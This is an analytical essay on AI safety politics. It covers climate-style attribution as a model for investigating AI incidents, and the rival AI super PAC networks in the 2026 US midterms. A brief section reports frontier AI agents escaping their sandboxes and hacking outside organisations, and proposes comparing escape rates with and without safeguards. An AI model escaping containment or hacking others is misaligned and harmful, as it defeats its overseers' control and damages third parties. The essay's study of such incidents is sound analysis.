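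Scientists often express the effect of human emissions on an extreme event as a probability ratio, PR = p₁ ÷ p₀, where p₁ is the chance of an event at least this extreme in today's climate and p₀ is the chance without those emissions.

A Japanese research centre used a related method on a rainstorm that killed 13 people in August 2026. Mynavi News' *千葉豪雨など今夏3件の大雨は温暖化が発生リスク高める WACが分析* (2026) reports that, given similar air pressure patterns, the chance of more than 200 millimetres of rain in 48 hours was 21% with warming and 9% without it, a ratio of about 2.3. The centre examined six storms that summer. It found that warming had raised the risk in three and got the opposite result for one. It wanted more comparable cases for the other two.

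World Weather Attribution can work quickly because it settles its methods beforehand. In *A protocol for probabilistic extreme event attribution analyses*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2020) set out rules for choosing events by their impact, not by the expected result, and for checking that the records and models are good enough. They also recommend keeping templates for four possible findings: more likely, less likely, no change, and impossible to tell. They want teams to publicise all four equally, and their examples include a cold spell in Peru that climate change had made much less likely.

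The group gives reporters a number, a short summary and scientists to quote. When the evidence is incomplete, it gives them a qualified answer. A glacier collapse in the Himalayas killed around 1,400 people in late August 2026, and the group published its study about three weeks later. Stanway reports in *Climate change likely to have helped trigger Nepal glacier collapse, scientists say* that the researchers thought warming had very probably contributed but could not determine its exact role.

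In *Taking Us for Fools*, Pielke (2026) objects that the method assumes its conclusion, because it links any trend in local weather to global temperature. Applied to baseball, it would make warming responsible for the record number of home runs in 2019. Pielke also complains that climate philanthropies fund the group and that it publishes its reports without peer review.

The baseball example shows the risk of relying on weather records alone. Pielke thinks the model comparison has the same flaw, but climate models are built on physics that connects warming with heat and rain, and no such physics explains home runs. The group also gives no estimate when the records and models conflict. It has published 26 of its more than 100 rapid studies in peer-reviewed journals.

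### An equivalent for AI incidents

Nobody seems to offer anything comparable for AI. Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain press reports and include no estimates of causes. OpenAI asked two outside groups to assess the Hugging Face attack, but the company chose the investigators and controlled the evidence.

Investigators would have an easier job than climate scientists in one respect, because a company can run the same model in the same sandbox many times, while no one can rerun a storm. If a model escaped in 40 of 1,000 runs without its safeguards and in 2 of 1,000 with them, the probability ratio would be 20, and reporters could say that removing the safeguards made escape 20 times as likely.

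An independent group would need to negotiate access to the model and its logs before an incident. It could also agree on its questions in advance, such as whether the model had ignored instructions and whether an older model would have done the same. It should have a template ready for reporting that an alarming story had an ordinary explanation.

The larger difficulty is AI's short record. Climate scientists can use more than a century of measurements, while the first known escapes by frontier agents date from 2026. Investigators may also learn little from one model's ratio about its successor, which could appear within months. Such a service could explain particular incidents but not estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

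### Organised denial and false balance

From about 1990, opponents of climate policy worked to cast doubt on the science as well as on proposed laws. Skocpol cites a study by Jacques, Dunlap and Freeman, which found that 130 of 141 books disputing environmental problems, published between 1972 and 2005, came from conservative think tanks or from writers with ties to them. The writers also wrote opinion articles and appeared regularly on television.

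Reporters' habit of quoting both sides gave climate skeptics more weight than their standing among scientists justified. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They found that about 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, a practice critics call false balance.

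Climate advocates challenged the practice of balancing news reports with climate change deniers, partly by measuring how much scientists agreed. John Cook and colleagues reported in 2013 that 97% of the paper abstracts that took a position on the cause of warming attributed it to humans. Some campaigners also refused to debate people who denied this, and complained to editors who kept inviting them. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that they did not need a "denier" to balance a report.

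AI campaigners can't make the same request about extinction, because experts disagree about it. In the survey that Scott Alexander cites, a large minority of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale below 10%, so a reporter who quotes a sceptic is usually describing a real dispute. Campaigners have a better case about incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that their agents hacked outside organisations, so a reporter covering those events doesn't need to quote someone who denies them.

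AI campaigners may also have less time to recover from a defeat. After cap and trade failed, Congress passed no climate law of similar ambition until it subsidised clean energy in 2022, and it cut back many of those subsidies in 2025. Bill McKibben, who co-founded 350.org, objected in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that a bill modest enough to pass might do too little, because global warming has a deadline. People who expect superintelligence within a few years could say the same about disclosure laws. Skocpol thinks an imperfect law can still be worth having, because it is hard to repeal and later reformers can build on it. States have begun to build on each other's AI laws in this way, with Illinois adding the outside audits that California had left out.

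## The industry's counter-campaign and the 2026 elections

Parts of the AI industry built a national election network before Congress had passed any law on frontier AI, while oil and coal interests fought climate laws for decades. That network, Leading the Future, is a group of super PACs that began in August 2025. Within months, another network, Public First, formed to oppose it and later received money from Anthropic.

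### The case against regulation

Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China lead in AI, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) develops the point about innovation. It argues that because developers sell the same models across the country, a safety law in California or New York could in effect become federal regulation. Rules written now might also block useful applications that nobody has thought of yet.

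Advocates reply that states have passed few such laws and have made them compatible, as Demand Progress and its partners told Congress. The laws passed so far also restrict companies very little, since a company that publishes a safety plan can still release its model. The objection is stronger against mandatory approval before release, which could delay a good medical system as easily as a dangerous one.

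Regulation can also favour incumbents, because a large company can easily pay for lawyers and auditors that a start-up may not be able to afford. Industry leaders therefore sometimes welcome rules that keep rivals out, and Anthropic's support for regulation invites that suspicion. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift to Public First's non-profit arm in February, it answered that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models, and would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. California's SB 53 does reserve its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The argument that regulation favours incumbents is also awkward for Leading the Future, because its own donors include OpenAI's president and a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI.

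The argument about China is the hardest to answer for campaigners who want a slowdown. Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the Future of Life Institute's work as "doomerism" that will cede ground to China, TAG24 reports. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes Public Citizen's JB Branch, who replied that companies had used the race with China to resist rules for years, then asked governments for urgent help against AI-run cyberattacks. His charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't address whether China would catch up. Anthropic and Public First answer the argument better by proposing to regulate at home while restricting exports of advanced chips. An audit would cost a frontier company little compared with its spending on computing power. If only American companies paused, the US could lose its lead,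 which is why most campaigners ask for an international pause.

Opponents also say that a few rich donors drive the whole movement. They are largely right about the money, since one donor supplied nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's revenue in 2025. But the opponents' own money comes from even fewer people.

### Who pays for the two networks

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Both groups raise a very large fund, use it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and support friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future's two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, both previously held senior positions at Fairshake, according to the Center for AI Safety.

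| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One national framework instead of state laws | Stronger safeguards; no override of state laws without them |
| Largest known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman; Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million from those donors | Over $80 million by June 2026, by its own account |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
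| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, although its global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, which is probably 40% or less of what the non-profit has raised. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* describes the $40 million as half of the $80 million raised, but Public First Action announced that total in June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and Anthropic gave its second $20 million in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also personally gave the network $1 million.

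Anthropic (2026) stated in July that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a company that pays for a group's educational work frees other donations for elections. Most of those other donors are anonymous, because Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) and its super PACs can simply list it as their donor. Leading the Future's main donors appear in public filings, so on this point the side that wants transparency from AI companies is the less transparent one. (Leading the Future has its own non-profit, Build American AI, which can also keep its donors private.)

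Public First's co-founder Brad Carson is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Public First has taken money from Anthropic, but Americans for Responsible Innovation has not, because it refuses corporate money.

Other pro-industry groups also announced large budgets, though planned budgets in this field often shrink. Meta put $45 million into one super PAC to fight state AI bills and $65 million into two more, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reported on another group, Innovation Council Action.

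### Advertisements that leave out AI

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded an advertisement in Utah praising a Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs likewise praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. None of these advertisements mentioned AI. An earlier one for Gober came closest, referring to "promoting American technology investment", according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025).

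This makes sense if the aim is to elect a friendly legislator, since most voters care more about other subjects. It is also a way to warn other politicians. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks the spending, told NPR that whichever side won would use its victories to threaten other candidates. There is some evidence that the threat worked, although nobody can count the speeches and bills that politicians dropped because of it. In September 2026, as Common Dreams noted, Politico reported that Democratic advisers were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid AI regulation, for fear that super PACs would spend against them.

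### Pressure on a legislator and on non-profits

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored the frontier AI bill that died in February 2026 after the White House wrote to the state's Senate leader. The administration had also pressed Fiefia to drop it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* reports that he ran for the state Senate while attacking AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money, and won in June. Opposing a Republican president on AI did not end his career in a very Republican state, and he plans to continue working on AI in the Senate.

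OpenAI's critics had come under legal pressure in 2025. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, and OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it.

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company demanded his private messages about SB 53, a California bill Encode was supporting at the time, including his messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of using Elon Musk's lawsuit against it to intimidate critics and suggest that Musk was behind them all. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI wanted a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. Both men denied that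 Musk funded them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that such requests were normal in a lawsuit, and that because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, it was reasonable to ask why and who was paying. The brief explains why OpenAI would ask about Musk's money, but not why it demanded messages about a state bill, and the Midas Project had taken no part in the case. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena costs a small non-profit a far larger share of its budget than sending one costs a company like OpenAI.

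### The New York primary

Alex Bores, sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to win the seat. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in November, when he "wasn't even close to frontrunner status", according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025).

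In an early advertisement, a network opposed to strict AI laws attacked laws like the RAISE Act as a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation. Its later advertisements attacked Bores personally, pointing out that a super PAC belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 supporting him in 2022. The network had evidently concluded that Manhattan Democrats wanted AI safety, since one advertisement asked whether this was who should be "shaping AI safety for our kids".

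Bores's supporters answered with far more money. The table gives the main outside spending on the race. The figures for the two AI networks come from federal filings and a tally reproduced in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Later accounts put Public First's spending at about $15 million.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's network | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
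| Public First's network | For Bores | $13.2 million |
| You Can Push Back, launched by the crypto investor Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Dream NYC, backed mainly by one Anthropic and one OpenAI employee | For Bores | Over $1.7 million |
| A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Micah Lasher | $10 million |

By June, Bores and Lasher, another state legislator, led the polls. Lasher won on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 39.1% to Bores's 35%, and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third. The retiring congressman, Bloomberg and Governor Kathy Hochul backed Lasher. But he had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, and Leading the Future had not singled him out.

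Leading the Future could say that Bores, the legislator it had targeted, had lost, and that other candidates had seen how much it would spend. Safety groups could respond that the seat had gone to another supporter of the same law. Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. He also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate. Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

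Calvin is probably right that the attacks made Bores famous. But groups supporting Bores outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so it is impossible to separate the effect of anger at the attacks from that of about $18 million in favourable publicity. The attacks may also have attracted much of that money. The result does not prove that the attacks defeated Bores either, since Lasher had the support of the party establishment and $10 million from Bloomberg.

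### The networks pull back

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Sledge and the campaign finance experts he interviewed think the industry pulled back because it had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI. Public First also pulled back from the general election, although its position was popular, which suggests that Leading the Future's explanation is at least partly true.

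Leading the Future was also losing donors. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and that the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

That month some advocates began making their own threats. On 7 October Guardrails Action and other progressive groups sent candidates a list of demands. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that politicians who would not commit to AI safety regulations could expect "active, mobilized opposition". On the same day a super PAC with a similar name, Guardrails Alliance, announced it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates backed by Leading the Future, according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026).

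At least two of the three lost: Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles. Gomez lost to a democratic socialist, so a swing to the left among Democrats might explain his defeat, but a national swing against Republicans can't.

### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Several results pleased people who want AI regulation:

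- **Tomorrow Together**, a political action committee that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.
- **Data centres** lost almost everywhere. In 44 of the 45 local votes with complete counts, residents backed new restrictions or rejected new developments.
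- **South Carolina** elected a Democratic senator over Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on Graham, their largest bet on a competitive race that autumn, reports Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.
- **State legislators** who had written AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

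The networks' overall records suggest the opposite. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided at the time of the count. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. But Leading the Future backed many incumbents in safe seats, so its 85% success rate mostly reflects its choice of races. The same caution applies to Tomorrow Together. If each of its six candidates had an 80% chance of winning without its help, all six would win about one time in four (0.8⁶ = 0.26).

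The data centre votes are the clearest verdict on anything connected with AI, but some imposed bans while others only required a review. Just over half of those in the first counts were in Ohio, and places where residents had already organised against a project were more likely to hold a vote.

Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. The group may still get something for its money, because it mainly wants to prevent strict rules. As its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out, an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate, so the group can succeed by keeping a minority of senators on its side.

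### What would show that campaigning mattered

So far there is little evidence that AI as an issue changed votes, that voters were worried about the technology and not just the data centers, or that campaigners helped cause that worry. Crediting AI safety campaigners with these results would require showing all three.

In the exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but the question combined two subjects and voters could name as many factors as they liked. In the AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 voters, about a quarter called AI "crucial", while nine in ten called the cost of living crucial or major, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). In an October poll cited by the Cato Institute, fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the single most important issue.

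The election also has simpler explanations. The president's party usually loses midterms, and voters were angry about prices and the war with Iran, as The Straits Times' *Spending binge by Musk, crypto and AI hit voter wall* notes. Even opposition to data centres did not override party loyalty for most people. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby and still voted Republican.

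The best evidence that the issue moved votes is a memo from the Republican Senate campaign committee, quoted in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). In it, the committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Senator Jon Husted of Ohio lost his race. Strategists trying to win a race have a reason to be honest with one another about it. But the memo was about data centres, and Husted's opponent had campaigned on them without needing help from AI safety groups.

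For a better test, researchers could show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, economic policies and views on AI vary at random, and measure how much each affects their choice. They could ask separately about data centres, jobs and loss of control. A state ballot measure on safety tests for frontier models would reveal more about support for AI safety than another 45 votes on local construction.

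A group could measure the effect of campaigning by running the kind of randomised advertising test that would have suited Protect What's Human, using advertisements that mention AI and measuring their effect on votes. Without such a comparison, nobody can separate a campaign's influence from that of the summer's hacking or Jacob Coxon's resignation.

The new Congress's vote on preemption will be another test of the super PACs' influence. Researchers could compare the members each network supported with others of the same party, from similar districts, who held similar views on AI before the spending began. If the two groups vote alike, the super PACs will have gained very little from their spending.
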